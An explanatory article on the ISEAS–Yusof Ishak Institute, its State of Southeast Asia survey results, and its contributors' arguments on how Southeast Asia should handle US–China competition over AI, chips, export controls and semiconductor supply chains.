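# ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute on US–China Technology Competition in Southeast Asia

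## The institute, its survey and the technology in dispute

The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute is a research institute in Singapore that studies the politics, economies and societies of Southeast Asia. Singapore's Parliament created it in 1968 as the Institute of Southeast Asian Studies. It took its present name in 2015, in honour of the country's first president, but most people still call it ISEAS. Its researchers often write about how the region should live with the rivalry between the United States and China, which now extends to computer chips, data centres, AI systems and the companies that sell them. Southeast Asian countries buy technology from both powers, and the eleven members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, have not agreed on how to respond to pressure to favour one.

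ISEAS is a statutory board, which in Singapore is a public body with its own Act and governing board that answers to a ministry, in this case the Ministry of Education. The institute describes itself as an "autonomous organisation", which is a fair description of its legal form but does not mean it is distant from the state. The 1968 Act, as Singapore Statutes Online publishes it, provides for a Board of Trustees. The list of members that the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute (2024) posted in April 2024 includes a deputy secretary from the Strategy Group of the Prime Minister's Office and the Education Ministry's director of academic research. Their membership does not show that officials steer what the researchers write, but the institute publishes advice on how small states should handle Washington and Beijing, and some of its trustees work for the government of one such state, Singapore.

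The institute publishes *Trends in Southeast Asia*, a series of long papers, some the length of a short monograph, and *ISEAS Perspective*, a series of shorter policy papers on current questions, with references. Its commentary website, Fulcrum, carries pieces of about a thousand words for general readers. The institute also has three academic journals and a press with more than 2,000 titles. Its ASEAN Studies Centre, which it set up in 2008, produces the annual State of Southeast Asia survey.

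Fulcrum articles end with a note on who wrote them. Joanne Lin's, for instance, lists her as a senior fellow at ISEAS, coordinator of the ASEAN Studies Centre and a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many other contributors hold no post at the institute. An argument published under the ISEAS name is therefore primarily its writer's own, and the writers disagree about technology.

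### Who answers the survey

The survey began in 2019 and is now in its eighth edition. *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 2,008 people who filled in an online questionnaire between 5 January and 20 February 2026. The questionnaire was available in seven languages and took 20 to 35 minutes to complete.

The sample is purposive, meaning the organisers looked for people who fit a profile instead of drawing names at random. Respondents had to belong to one of five groups (business, government, research, civil society or media, and international organisations) and pass a screening on their knowledge of ASEAN and interest in current affairs. Of those surveyed, 42.9% came from business and 21.1% from government. Nine in ten had at least a bachelor's degree. The first edition, ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute's *The State of Southeast Asia* (2019),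 warned that its results were "not meant to be representative", and the 2026 edition likewise disclaims any definitive view of the region. A sample of this kind has no margin of error in the usual sense, because the larger population it represents is unknown. The results are best read as the opinions of people close enough to policy to influence it.

### China 52, United States 48

Most of the attention each year goes to the question of which rival ASEAN should choose if it had to align itself with one. In 2026, 52.0% of respondents chose China and 48.0% the United States. The United States had led in 2025 with 52.3%. China had led only once before, in 2024, as Joanne Lin notes in Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* (2026).

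Lin and colleagues calculate these percentages by working out China's share within each country and then averaging the countries. They give every member state equal weight because ASEAN decides by consensus and each government has the same say. Singapore had 246 respondents and Timor-Leste about 67, but each country accounts for one eleventh of the regional figure, so a single Timorese answer affects the result nearly four times as much as a Singaporean one. More than half of the Timorese respondents work for their government, a far higher share than in any other country surveyed.

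Timor-Leste joined ASEAN in October 2025, and 2026 is the first year in which its answers count towards the average. China would still lead without them, with an average of 51.4% across the other ten countries. In Timor-Leste, 58.2% of respondents chose China. Given the overall average, that share would have had to be at least 72% for the other ten countries to average 50% or less. China also leads without any weighting, since about 52.4% of all 2,008 respondents chose it.

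The country figures say more about the swing than the average does.

| Member state | Chose China, 2025 | Chose China, 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 47.1% | 66.3% | +19.2 |
| Timor-Leste | 40.9% | 58.2% | +17.3 |
| Vietnam | 26.5% | 40.8% | +14.3 |
| Philippines | 13.6% | 23.2% | +9.6 |
| Indonesia | 72.2% | 80.1% | +7.9 |
| Thailand | 55.6% | 55.0% | −0.6 |
| Laos | 51.0% | 49.7% | −1.3 |
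| Brunei | 55.0% | 53.5% | −1.5 |
| Malaysia | 70.8% | 68.0% | −2.8 |
| Myanmar | 42.3% | 38.6% | −3.7 |
| Cambodia | 43.0% | 39.0% | −4.0 |

China lost a little ground in six of the eleven countries. The regional result reversed because of large moves in the other five, above all in Singapore. Had Singapore's respondents answered as they did in 2025, China's share across the eleven would have been 50.3%, effectively a tie. The result is therefore better described as a souring of opinion on Washington among Singapore's professionals than as a Southeast Asian shift to China. Other answers from the same respondents support this, with the share who had little or no confidence that the United States will "do the right thing" rising from 47.2% to 62.6% in a year. Some of the movement may also come from a change in who took part, but there is no way to tell because the sample was purposive.

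Choosing China also does not mean trusting it. Across the region, 44.0% of respondents were confident that the United States would act well in the world, and 39.8% were confident that China would. Confidence in Japan was much higher, at 65.6%. Of those who named China as the region's most influential economic power, 55.4% said they were worried about its growing influence. Of those who named the United States, 53.8% were worried, up from 43.2% the year before.

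Comparisons with the early editions need particular care. Tang (2020), in *Is "Not Taking Sides" a Viable Option for ASEAN?*, reported that 53.6% of respondents that year chose the United States, although majorities in seven of the ten member states chose China. If the countries had been weighted equally, Singapore, Vietnam and the Philippines would have to have averaged about 12% for China to produce that total, which is hard to believe of Singapore. The 2020 figure was more likely a straight count of respondents, in which case a trend from 2020 to 2026 would combine two different measures.

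### Hedging

When Lin and colleagues asked how ASEAN should best respond to the rivalry, only 6.3% of respondents thought that it had to pick a side. In Singapore, where two thirds chose China in the hypothetical forced choice, the figure was 1.6%. Overall, 55.2% wanted ASEAN to strengthen its resilience and unity to fend off pressure from both powers, 24.1% wanted it to continue siding with neither, and 14.4% wanted it to look for third parties.

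This preference is usually called hedging. A country hedges when it keeps useful ties with rival powers to avoid depending on or being bound to either. In Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia* (2026), Lin and her colleague at the institute, Melinda Martinus, write that the region needs China for trade and supply chains, and the United States for security, technology and investment. They say it fully trusts neither, so it adds partners who can each supply something specific. Asked whom ASEAN should turn to as a hedge against the uncertainties of the rivalry, 37.7% of respondents named the European Union and 34.2% Japan. Lin and Martinus concede that neither can replace American security or Chinese trade, but say both offer credibility on rules "without strategic pressure".

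"Resilience and unity" leaves many policy questions open, including whose equipment a minister should buy. Respondents can easily endorse it in a questionnaire because they give up nothing by doing so.

### What the survey has asked about technology

None of the 43 questions in the survey's 2026 edition deals with AI, chips or data centres. The only question on digital matters is about the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, an ASEAN pact on digital trade on which negotiators reached substantial agreement in late 2025. In response, 44.8% of respondents expected the pact to contribute significantly to digital skills and regional digital trade, while 21.0% expected a limited effect because standards and capabilities differ so much between members.

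In the one other question close to the subject, Lin and colleagues asked the 658 respondents who expected better relations with Washington what might spoil their good impression of it. The most common answer, at 43.4%, was American use of "sanctions, tariffs, and other trade measures" to punish other countries, double the 2025 share. Restrictions on chip sales could fall under that heading, but the answers came after a year of sweeping American tariffs, and there is no way to separate the two. Nobody asked respondents what they want in AI, so citing the survey as evidence of that stretches a general finding about the two powers.

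The 2020 edition asked respondents directly which companies they would prefer to build 5G mobile networks. The centre's staff polled 1,308 people in late 2019, when Washington was urging governments to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks. *Why is Samsung cool, Chinese tech brands cold and US brands domineering?* (Sim, 2020) reports that 39% chose Samsung of South Korea, a quarter chose Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE, and 13% chose American ones. The survey team wrote that a 5G contract could count as "a vote of confidence and trust in the developer's country".

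The results fit that reading only in part. In the same survey, 60.4% of respondents had little or no confidence in China to do the right thing, against 49.7% for the United States, yet Chinese vendors beat American ones by almost two to one. Geddie (2020) reported for Reuters that Chinese firms came first outright in Laos, Cambodia and Malaysia. Respondents seem to have judged the products as well as the countries behind them. The United States had no maker of complete 5G networks on the scale of Huawei or Sweden's Ericsson, so respondents who chose an American vendor were choosing a product that was barely on sale.

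Stated preferences were a weak guide to what the region bought in 5G. South China Morning Post's *Huawei and 5G* described a market that Huawei and ZTE still dominated, with Ericsson and Nokia of Finland making inroads. Some operators spread their orders: Globe Telecom in the Philippines planned to buy a fifth of its 5G equipment from companies other than Huawei, and Axiata in Malaysia intended to use two vendors. Almost four years after the poll, *What's Next for 5G in Southeast Asia?* (Harjani and Priyandita, 2023) called the region's handling of the security worries measured and attributed it to development needs. There is little reason to expect stated preferences to be a better guide to purchases in AI.

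### Chips, export controls and the AI stack

The American position is much stronger in AI than it was in 5G, and it rests on hardware. Advanced AI chips carry out vast numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers link thousands of them to train a model, and need more to run it for users. The best known are the top graphics processors from Nvidia, a Californian company.

The United States restricts the sale of these chips through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods or technology may go to certain buyers or places. The controls still apply after the goods leave the United States, so a chip lawfully shipped to Malaysia may need another American licence before anyone sends it on to China. Sending it there in breach of the rules is called diversion. Washington has revised its chip rules repeatedly since 2022. The rules affect Southeast Asia both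 as a buyer of chips and as a possible transit point.

Chips are the bottom layer of what the industry calls the AI stack. Above them are the data centres that house and power them, then cloud software, then AI models, and at the top the applications that people use. The layers need not come from the same country. A bank in Jakarta could offer its customers an assistant built on a Chinese model, running on an American company's cloud service and Nvidia chips, in a building owned by a Singaporean firm. A government that wants to hedge can therefore choose American suppliers for some layers and Chinese ones for others, as long as both powers allow the mixture.

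Southeast Asian countries have the least room to hedge at the chip layer. A telephone company with doubts about Huawei could turn to Ericsson or Nokia, but neither the European Union nor Japan, the survey respondents' preferred partners for hedging, has a maker of AI processors on Nvidia's scale.

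## Three answers to US–China AI rivalry

Most of the survey's respondents want to avoid choosing a side, but governments still have to decide whose technology to buy and which agreements to sign. Writers ISEAS published in 2025 and 2026 give three kinds of advice: keep dealing with both powers, pool the region's efforts, or plan for Chinese firms to lead in the AI that runs factories. None recommends joining one camp outright.

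### Staying in the middle

In Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition* (2025), Ryan Hass argues for dealing with both powers. Hass directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, worked on China at the US National Security Council from 2013 to 2017, and has been a visiting senior fellow at ISEAS. He writes that leaders in both countries believe dominance in AI will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, so each country wants others to use its technology. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offers the full American AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Chinese firms court developing countries with open models, which users can download and adapt.

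Hass thinks two aims of American policy conflict, which gives Southeast Asian governments leverage. Washington wants to stop restricted chips from reaching China through the region, and he expects it to step up sanctions and law enforcement. It also wants the same countries to buy American AI, and if it pushes too hard they may turn to Chinese suppliers. He advises governments to be firm with both powers about their own goals, to keep ideology out of technology purchases, and to warn that capricious rules will deter long-term investment in either side's products. He concedes that staying between the two powers will be uncomfortable, but argues that exclusive alignment would leave a country with fewer options and be "dangerous".

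He does not spell out the danger, but there has since been an example. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to restrict its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to US nationals. Washington later lifted the order. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski 2026) cites the order as a reason for ASEAN to resist American calls for allegiance. India lost access even though it had joined a US-led AI grouping four months earlier. *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (Simanjuntak 2026) reports that India then asked Washington for assurances that this would not happen again.

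Hass's case is weakest on how much leverage the region has. A government can plausibly threaten to switch to Chinese models and applications, but a threat to switch to Chinese chips is much less convincing. He also writes as if the region could decide on its own to stay in the middle, when that depends partly on what Washington and Beijing will tolerate.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

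Each power now has its own grouping. Pax Silica is the US State Department's programme for securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. Simanjuntak reports that it began in December 2025 with seven signatories and had 24 by June 2026. The Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* points out that the programme's two-page declaration is non-binding and has no enforcement mechanism.

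China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It had 38 members by 19 August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). WAICO promises members training, help matching AI suppliers with users, and support for a larger United Nations role in governing AI.

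Singapore and the Philippines are the only ASEAN members that have signed Pax Silica. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar as founders of WAICO, with Vietnam and Brunei joining soon afterwards. Thailand and Timor-Leste were in neither grouping at that point.

The count of seven to two overstates the region's commitment to China. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia did so in February 2026. All three deals have provisions on critical minerals, and Simanjuntak describes them as binding. These three countries are founders of the Chinese organisation, yet on paper they have greater obligations to the United States than Singapore has under Pax Silica. Wong and colleagues' statement that Malaysia and Indonesia have "stayed out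 of the fray" is true only of the American grouping.

The two ASEAN signatories had different reasons to join Pax Silica. The Philippines gets a 4,000-acre industrial zone on Luzon and closer ties with the country it relies on for security. Simanjuntak sees membership as an easy way for Singapore to counterbalance its trade with China. Beijing has nonetheless invited Singapore to join WAICO. In a parliamentary answer on 9 September, Singapore's digital minister said the government would consider the invitation alongside its other engagements, and that "there is no ASEAN position on either WAICO or Pax Silica" (MDDI 2026).

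Washington may not allow dual membership. In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The letter warns that membership in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives", according to the text published by The Jerusalem Post. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both. Reuters could not establish when officials meant to send the undated draft or whether they might change it first.

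If Washington enforced such a rule, Singapore and the Philippines could not join WAICO without giving up Pax Silica. The seven ASEAN members of WAICO would lose the chance to sign a two-page declaration, which would be a small loss unless Washington attached investment to it. The passages that Reuters quoted concern membership, not purchases, so the middle course that Hass recommends is narrowing faster in diplomacy than in trade. Dylan Loh, who studies foreign policy at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, says in the university's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) that the powers have always applied pressure but are now "much more prepared to do so publicly", which makes it harder for a small state to put off an answer.

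ISEAS's writers on AI rivalry have written more about the Chinese proposal than about the organisation that resulted from it. In 2025, Hass contrasted the proposal with American hostility to a larger UN role, and judged China supportive of the UN "at least rhetorically". Tobias Burgers and Tran Thao Nguyen wrote for Fulcrum after both groupings existed but mention neither, although the regional consortium they propose would need members from both.

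### Hedging together

In Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption* (2026), Burgers and Tran describe governments that want to be more than customers of the United States and China and are trying to build a "third stack" of their own. Burgers teaches at Fulbright University Vietnam. Tran works for the education arm of FPT, the Vietnamese technology company they use as their main example.

Vietnam has gone furthest in legislation, passing the region's first AI law and a law on the digital technology industry. It treats digital systems as strategic assets and requires their data to meet localisation rules. FPT, which Burgers and Tran describe as state-linked, uses Nvidia chips in what it calls an AI Factory and offers models through its own cloud. Another Vietnamese developer, VinAI, has built PhoGPT, a Vietnamese-language model. Vietnam thus combines foreign hardware with local software and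 local control of data.

Zenobia Chan's Straits Times article *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) proposes a useful test for such arrangements. She writes that dependence becomes a vulnerability when a customer cannot replace a supplier quickly, affordably and without serious disruption. FPT can decide where it keeps its customers' data and which model it offers them, but it has no say in whether Washington will let Nvidia sell it the next generation of chips.

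National language models are also a partial hedge. Singapore's state-backed AI programme developed SEA-LION, a family of open models, because the leading foreign systems under-represent the region's languages and cultures. Chan notes that a cheap model that handles Khmer or Lao badly is of little use in clinics and government offices. Local models give a country some protection against foreign developers who neglect its languages, but less against losing access to foreign models. Burgers and Tran find that most of these efforts adapt American or Chinese models, producing "domestically adapted platforms instead of domestically controlled AI stacks". A team that has downloaded an open model can keep using it, but has no guarantee of getting the next one.

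Burgers and Tran want ASEAN to consider pooling these efforts. They adapt a proposal by Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan for the national AI laboratories of middle powers to form a public–private consortium modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker, and sell their products as a public utility. In the ASEAN version, governments would agree on common rules, while states and companies would together develop chip and cloud capacity and perhaps competitive AI models. The best argument for pooling is that no Southeast Asian country can match the computing power, talent or data of the American and Chinese industries, and eleven small programmes would duplicate a good deal of work.

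Burgers and Tran do not say who would fund or govern the consortium. The history of Airbus suggests that both questions are hard. Airbus began in 1970 as a French and German partnership, not a project of the whole European Community, and other countries joined later. Governments advanced much of the development money, partly because each could expect factory work in return, since wings could be built in one country and fuselages in another. An AI consortium would have less work to share among its sponsors, because a training run usually takes place in one or two data centres and employs few people.

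Singapore is the obvious funder, but its taxpayers might ask why they should pay for models for much larger neighbours. Poorer members could offer little money and few specialists. Wong and colleagues argue that for Cambodia and Laos, hedging matters far less than building basic capacity. They report a shortage even in Malaysia, which needs 50,000 engineers and produces 5,000 engineering graduates a year. Japan might contribute, and VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development* summarises a Fulcrum article from April 2026 on building models jointly with Tokyo. Japanese money would ease the burden, but Japan would presumably want a say in how the consortium spent it.

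ASEAN's usual consensus rule would give every member a veto over budgets and suppliers. Singapore takes the chair in 2027, and Lowy Institute's *Singapore's job as ASEAN chair* (2026) recommends a rule on who may act when members cannot agree in time. A consortium of a few willing members would be closer to how Airbus began. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam are plausible founders. They are split between Pax Silica and WAICO, but neither grouping's published aims would stop them from working together. They would still have to buy American chips, so Washington would have considerable influence over a project meant to reduce dependence on it.

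### Planning for Chinese leadership in factories

John Lee expects Southeast Asia's choices to depend more on robots than on chatbots. He runs the consultancy East West Futures, has been a visiting fellow at ISEAS and was an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany. His *ISEAS Perspective* paper of October 2025, which the institute adapted for Fulcrum as *The AI-Robotics Revolution, China-US Rivalry and Southeast Asia*, is about "embodied AI", the combination of AI with robotics. He devotes most of the paper to why Southeast Asia should prepare for embodied AI and why China is best placed to lead it, although Burgers and Tran cite him as recommending a niche outside that field.

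He begins with factories. By 2023 China accounted for half of the world's industrial robot installations, and by 2024 Chinese makers held more than half of the domestic market. China has a huge manufacturing sector, an ageing workforce and a state able to push automation through despite job losses. Robots also need data from physical work. That data is scarce and simulations cannot yet replace it, but a country with more robots in use collects more of it, which helps its firms build better robots.

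Supply chains reinforce the advantage. A robot needs batteries, sensors, motors and electronics as well as software, and Chinese policy has promoted all of these industries for decades. Lee cites a survey in which about half of the listed companies that assemble humanoid robots or make their components were Chinese. Chinese firms were less prominent in the "brain", the chips and software that direct the robot.

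Humanoid robot prices have fallen quickly. The Chinese company UniTree launched one at $16,000 in May 2024 and was selling another for $5,900 by the time Lee wrote, while Tesla projected a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for its Optimus once in mass production. These figures suggest that China has a large cost advantage, but its size is uncertain because list prices don't show how much factory work a robot can do, and Lee calls UniTree a low-cost specialist even within China. Chinese open models could make the software cheaper too. Lee thinks small firms in Southeast Asia, most of which have little money for technology, would benefit most from such tools.

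Chinese robots are already arriving in Southeast Asia. China's exports of factory robots grew by almost 60% in the first half of 2025, and Vietnam and Thailand were among the top three destinations. Chinese carmakers and their suppliers are building plants in the region and bringing their automation methods with them. The Shanghai robot maker Fourier has laboratories in Singapore and Malaysia.

Lee supports this case with two broader claims about AI that have proved less accurate. He wrote that developers probably could not advance much longer simply by building more and larger data centres, because returns were diminishing and electricity was running short. But in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks and beaten the previous trend. Google attributes the above-trend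 score of its Gemini 4 Argon partly to additional computing power, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Power supply limits construction in many places, but it has not stopped progress at the frontier. Efficiency has improved as Lee expected, though not only in China. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

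Lee also claimed that tools such as ChatGPT lacked profitable applications at scale. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Lee underestimated demand, but he has so far been right to doubt the profits, at least at OpenAI.

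Neither error much weakens his argument about factories, where China's advantage rests on manufacturing. In September 2026, Wong and colleagues still judged Chinese firms to be ahead in applying AI, particularly in manufacturing and logistics. It is less clear which country will lead in the software that controls robots. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This proof of concept does not show that American firms can deploy robots as widely or cheaply as Chinese firms, but it makes it plausible that a factory in Thailand will one day want Chinese robots with American software.

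Lee's warning about export licences applies directly to such a factory. He writes that Washington could conceivably license AI hardware only to buyers who use no Chinese robot components, models or AI hardware. He cites as precedents the Biden administration's rule on connected vehicles and the Trump administration's 2025 guidance against using Chinese AI chips. Such a condition would do more harm than the draft Pax Silica letter. A government can decline to join an organisation with little harm, but a manufacturer with Chinese robots on its production line would have to replace them or do without the American product. Lee suggests Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as alternative partners in robotics, which would reduce the risk but might mean giving up the low prices that make Chinese equipment attractive.

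### What Chinese firms have already built

China's earlier digital expansion gives some idea of how its AI might spread. The Digital Silk Road is the technology side of the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's overseas infrastructure programme. Wang Zheng (2024), an associate fellow at ISEAS, used a dataset from the International Institute for Strategic Studies to examine 176 of its projects in Southeast Asia up to 2020. Every country then in ASEAN had at least one, and Indonesia, Singapore and Malaysia together had just over half. Private companies, led by Huawei, Alibaba and ZTE, were the parent entities behind 79% of the projects. The dataset counts training and exchange programmes alongside data centres, so it is a better guide to how widely Chinese organisations were active than to how much they invested.

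Wang updates the record on 5G, cables and e-commerce to 2023. Huawei built a 5G hospital system in Thailand, and Huawei and ZTE both signed preliminary agreements with Indonesian operators. China Unicom invested in submarine cables, and HMN Tech, which Huawei once owned, supplied or installed others. Alibaba put $845 million into the online retailer Lazada in July 2023. Later that year Indonesia banned sales on social media platforms, which hurt TikTok's shopping business. TikTok then said it would spend $1.5 billion to acquire the local retailer Tokopedia.

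Wang sees the Digital Silk Road mostly as an extension of a search for markets that Chinese companies had begun before Beijing gave it a name, and he cautions against exaggerating the geopolitical motive. A different John Lee, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, takes nearly the opposite view in *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia* (2026). He describes the Belt and Road as a strategic blueprint for a China-centred zone in which American firms would operate at a great disadvantage. Google sponsored the research for his paper. Both accounts may be partly right, since a company can seek customers while its government sees a strategic benefit in the sale.

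The obstacles Wang lists suggest that Chinese dominance is not assured. Beijing's tighter control of private technology companies conflicts with their pursuit of profit. Chinese law requires them to assist state intelligence work, which worries host governments. American competitors held roughly 70% of the region's digital market when he wrote, and US restrictions limited Chinese firms' access to key technologies. He also stresses that host governments can say no, as Indonesia did to TikTok. This is easier with an app than with infrastructure, because a regulator can halt online sales within days, but an operator may need years to replace a 5G network.

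## Semiconductors: does the rivalry help or harm the region?

Southeast Asia buys its AI processors from abroad, but its factories make or finish a large share of the world's ordinary chips and sell to both the US and China. ISEAS's writers generally agree that the rivalry has brought those factories business, but they disagree about how long this will last and what the downsides will be.

### Who makes what

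Engineers first design a chip's circuits in software. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds many copies of the chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. In the last stage, a factory cuts up the wafer, mounts each chip in a protective package with electrical contacts, and tests it. The Diplomat (2024) calls assembly and testing the least complex stage and the one that adds the least value. Advanced packaging, which stacks several chips so that they work as one, is more demanding.

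Most of Southeast Asia's chip work is in that last stage. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's assembly, packaging and testing, according to Fulcrum's *ASEAN’s Regional Ambitions for the Semiconductor Industry* (2025), by trade compliance consultant George Tan and ISEAS economist Maria Monica Wihardja. Singapore also has fabs, and produces about 20% of the world's chipmaking equipment. Tan and Wihardja's earlier Fulcrum article, *Will Southeast Asian Countries Pass the US’ Heightened Export Controls?* (2025), gives each country's exports of integrated circuits and parts in 2023 (2022 for Vietnam).

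| Country | Main work in chips | Exports to China | Exports to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Fabrication, equipment, research | $19.1bn | $3.9bn |
| Malaysia | Assembly, testing and packaging; some fabrication and design | $13.3bn | $6.8bn |
| Vietnam | Assembly and packaging; some research | $6.8bn | $0.6bn |
| Philippines | Assembly, testing and packaging | $3.3bn | $2.8bn |
| Thailand | Assembly and packaging | $0.8bn | $0.7bn |

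The other six ASEAN members barely take part in the semiconductor trade with China. Indonesia, the largest of them, sold China $43 million worth of semiconductors. Singapore and Malaysia made three quarters of ASEAN's semiconductor sales to China, so any gain or loss from the US–China rivalry falls mainly on them.

Robert Walker of the Lowy Institute, an Australian research body, gives a larger total in the institute's *Between the superpowers* (2026), putting the region's chip exports in 2023 at $258 billion, or 28% of the world's. This overstates what the region earns, because customs officials record a chip's full value even if the exporting country only packaged it. Walker notes that assembly, testing and packaging may account for as little as 6% of the supply chain's value. About $64 billion of the exports were between ASEAN countries, so some chips were probably counted twice.

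### The case for the middle

Kristina Fong, a fellow at ISEAS's ASEAN Studies Centre, made the optimistic case in Fulcrum's *ASEAN Economies in the Tech Supply Chain Sweet Spot?* (2024). Companies that wanted to rely less on China were moving investment to Southeast Asia, and some of it was going into more valuable work than assembly. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries had opened a fabrication plant in Singapore in September 2023, and Germany's Infineon was planning a very large one for power chips in Malaysia. In a survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, 40% of respondents wanted or planned to redirect investment, especially to ASEAN. In a separate European survey, only 11% had already moved any investment out of China.

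Fong adds that being in the middle of the supply chain "may offer a measure of strategic protection". She does not explain how, but presumably neither power could cut the region off without hurting its own companies. She also warns that a larger role could bring more scrutiny and tighter rules of origin, which determine the country a product counts as coming from.

In *The Impacts of Supply Chain Reconfiguration on ASEAN Economies* (2024), Aufa Doarest of the World Bank Group and Wihardja looked for these benefits in the data, first comparing shares of American chip imports. ASEAN and China each supplied 34% in 2017. By 2022 ASEAN's share had risen to 48% and China's had halved to 17%. The shares are more useful than the dollar amounts, which vary widely between sources. ASEAN's 48% would be worth about $42 billion, whereas Walker counts a little over $19 billion of chip exports to the United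 States in 2023. Differences in product codes and in how customs officials treat goods that pass through third countries may explain part of the gap.

Doarest and Wihardja used OECD value-added figures, which trace where the inputs to a country's industry come from and who buys its manufactures. They chose these because trade shares don't show how much of an export a country made itself. In 1995 ASEAN relied three times as heavily on American industrial inputs as on Chinese ones. By 2020 it relied more than five times as heavily on Chinese inputs as on American ones, and China bought nearly 1.5 times as much of its manufactures as the United States did. The United States was the largest foreign investor, with $37 billion in 2022 against China's $16 billion. New investment in chips and electronic components reached almost $9.5 billion that year, six times the annual average for 2010 to 2019.

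Doarest and Wihardja use these figures to argue that making ASEAN choose one supply chain would be "impossible and disruptive". A country that chose the American supply chain would have to replace its main foreign source of inputs, while a country that chose the Chinese one would risk losing its largest investor and a key source of new technology. They do not estimate what either choice would cost. Their value-added figures cover whole economies, not chips, and end two years before Washington's sweeping chip controls of October 2022. Their databases leave out Taiwan, which sold ASEAN almost $40 billion worth of chips and parts in 2024. The paper is therefore good evidence that the region depends on both powers, but weaker evidence about chips. Doarest and Wihardja expect the gains to be temporary, and think that a worse rupture could cause losses that exceed them.

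### Spared from tariffs, so far

American trade policy since 2025 has tested Fong's idea of protection. President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025 applied to Southeast Asian goods but exempted semiconductors. The Supreme Court struck those tariffs down in early 2026. In January 2026 Washington imposed a 25% tariff on advanced chips. Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that this tariff covers a narrow range of AI accelerators and exempts those bound for American data centres. It does not cover most of the chips Southeast Asia exports.

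The exemption may not last. Walker considers a broad chip tariff unlikely because it would cost the American economy too much. But in September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington was looking to impose one, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Such exemptions would protect multinationals more than the countries that host their factories, and might lead companies to build their next factories in America. On 25 November the administration also proposed new tariffs over what it calls excess industrial capacity, with no start date, according to AsiaOne's *Trump proposes new tariffs on 14 partners including Singapore, Malaysia and China* (2026). The most important question for Fong's argument is whether the final version exempts chips again.

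Southeast Asia's position between the United States and China was not enough to protect its solar industry, which Chinese investment had built. The region exported almost $20 billion of solar cells and panels in 2023, over three quarters of them to the United States. Washington then raised its duties, and by the end of 2025 American solar imports from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam had fallen by 85%. The chip industry has different owners. Walker finds that firms from the United States, Europe and the advanced East Asian economies supplied more than 90% of the foreign investment in it, while China has supplied 1.8% of the investment in new projects since 2003. Having those owners probably protects the region's chip factories more than their position between the two powers does.

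If so, Malaysia's welcome for Chinese chip companies carries a risk. In Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and the Chip Wars* (2024), John Lee of East West Futures lists 24 major foreign chip projects since 2021. Three are Chinese, all in Malaysia. One of these belongs to XFusion, a former Huawei subsidiary that was preparing to produce graphics processors in Penang.

### How a rule in Washington costs a factory an order

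Wihardja and Tan wrote their article on export controls in early 2025, soon after the Biden administration tightened them. They focused on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American components or technology.

If Washington adds a type of chipmaking machine to its control list, a plant in Singapore that makes those machines with some American parts may need an American licence to sell them to a Chinese fab. The plant has to check its parts and customers, which costs money even if it gets the licence. If Washington refuses or takes too long, the plant loses the order. Its profits fall, and the parent company has less reason to expand in Singapore. Singapore exported $6.4 billion of such equipment to China in 2023, four times what it sold to the United States. Malaysia sold China only $23 million, so the same rule would do much less damage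 there.

The last step, lost investment, does not yet appear in the totals. Walker reports a surge of American investment in chip projects in Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam in 2025, the year after the rule. Companies may have planned some of those projects earlier, and the surge might have been larger without the controls. Even so, the evidence so far counts against the prediction that controls would deter investors.

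Lost orders are easier to find, though many seem to be only an indirect result of American controls. China's imports of Southeast Asian chips fell by almost 22% between their peak in 2021 and 2024. Walker attributes this partly to China's property slump, but mainly to Beijing's response to the controls, a drive for self-sufficiency with more than $150 billion in government support. When a Chinese manufacturer switches to a domestic supplier, a Malaysian or Philippine factory can lose orders for chips that no American rule covers. Walker says this is probably the industry's greatest long-term challenge. Licences and exemptions from Washington would do little to address it.

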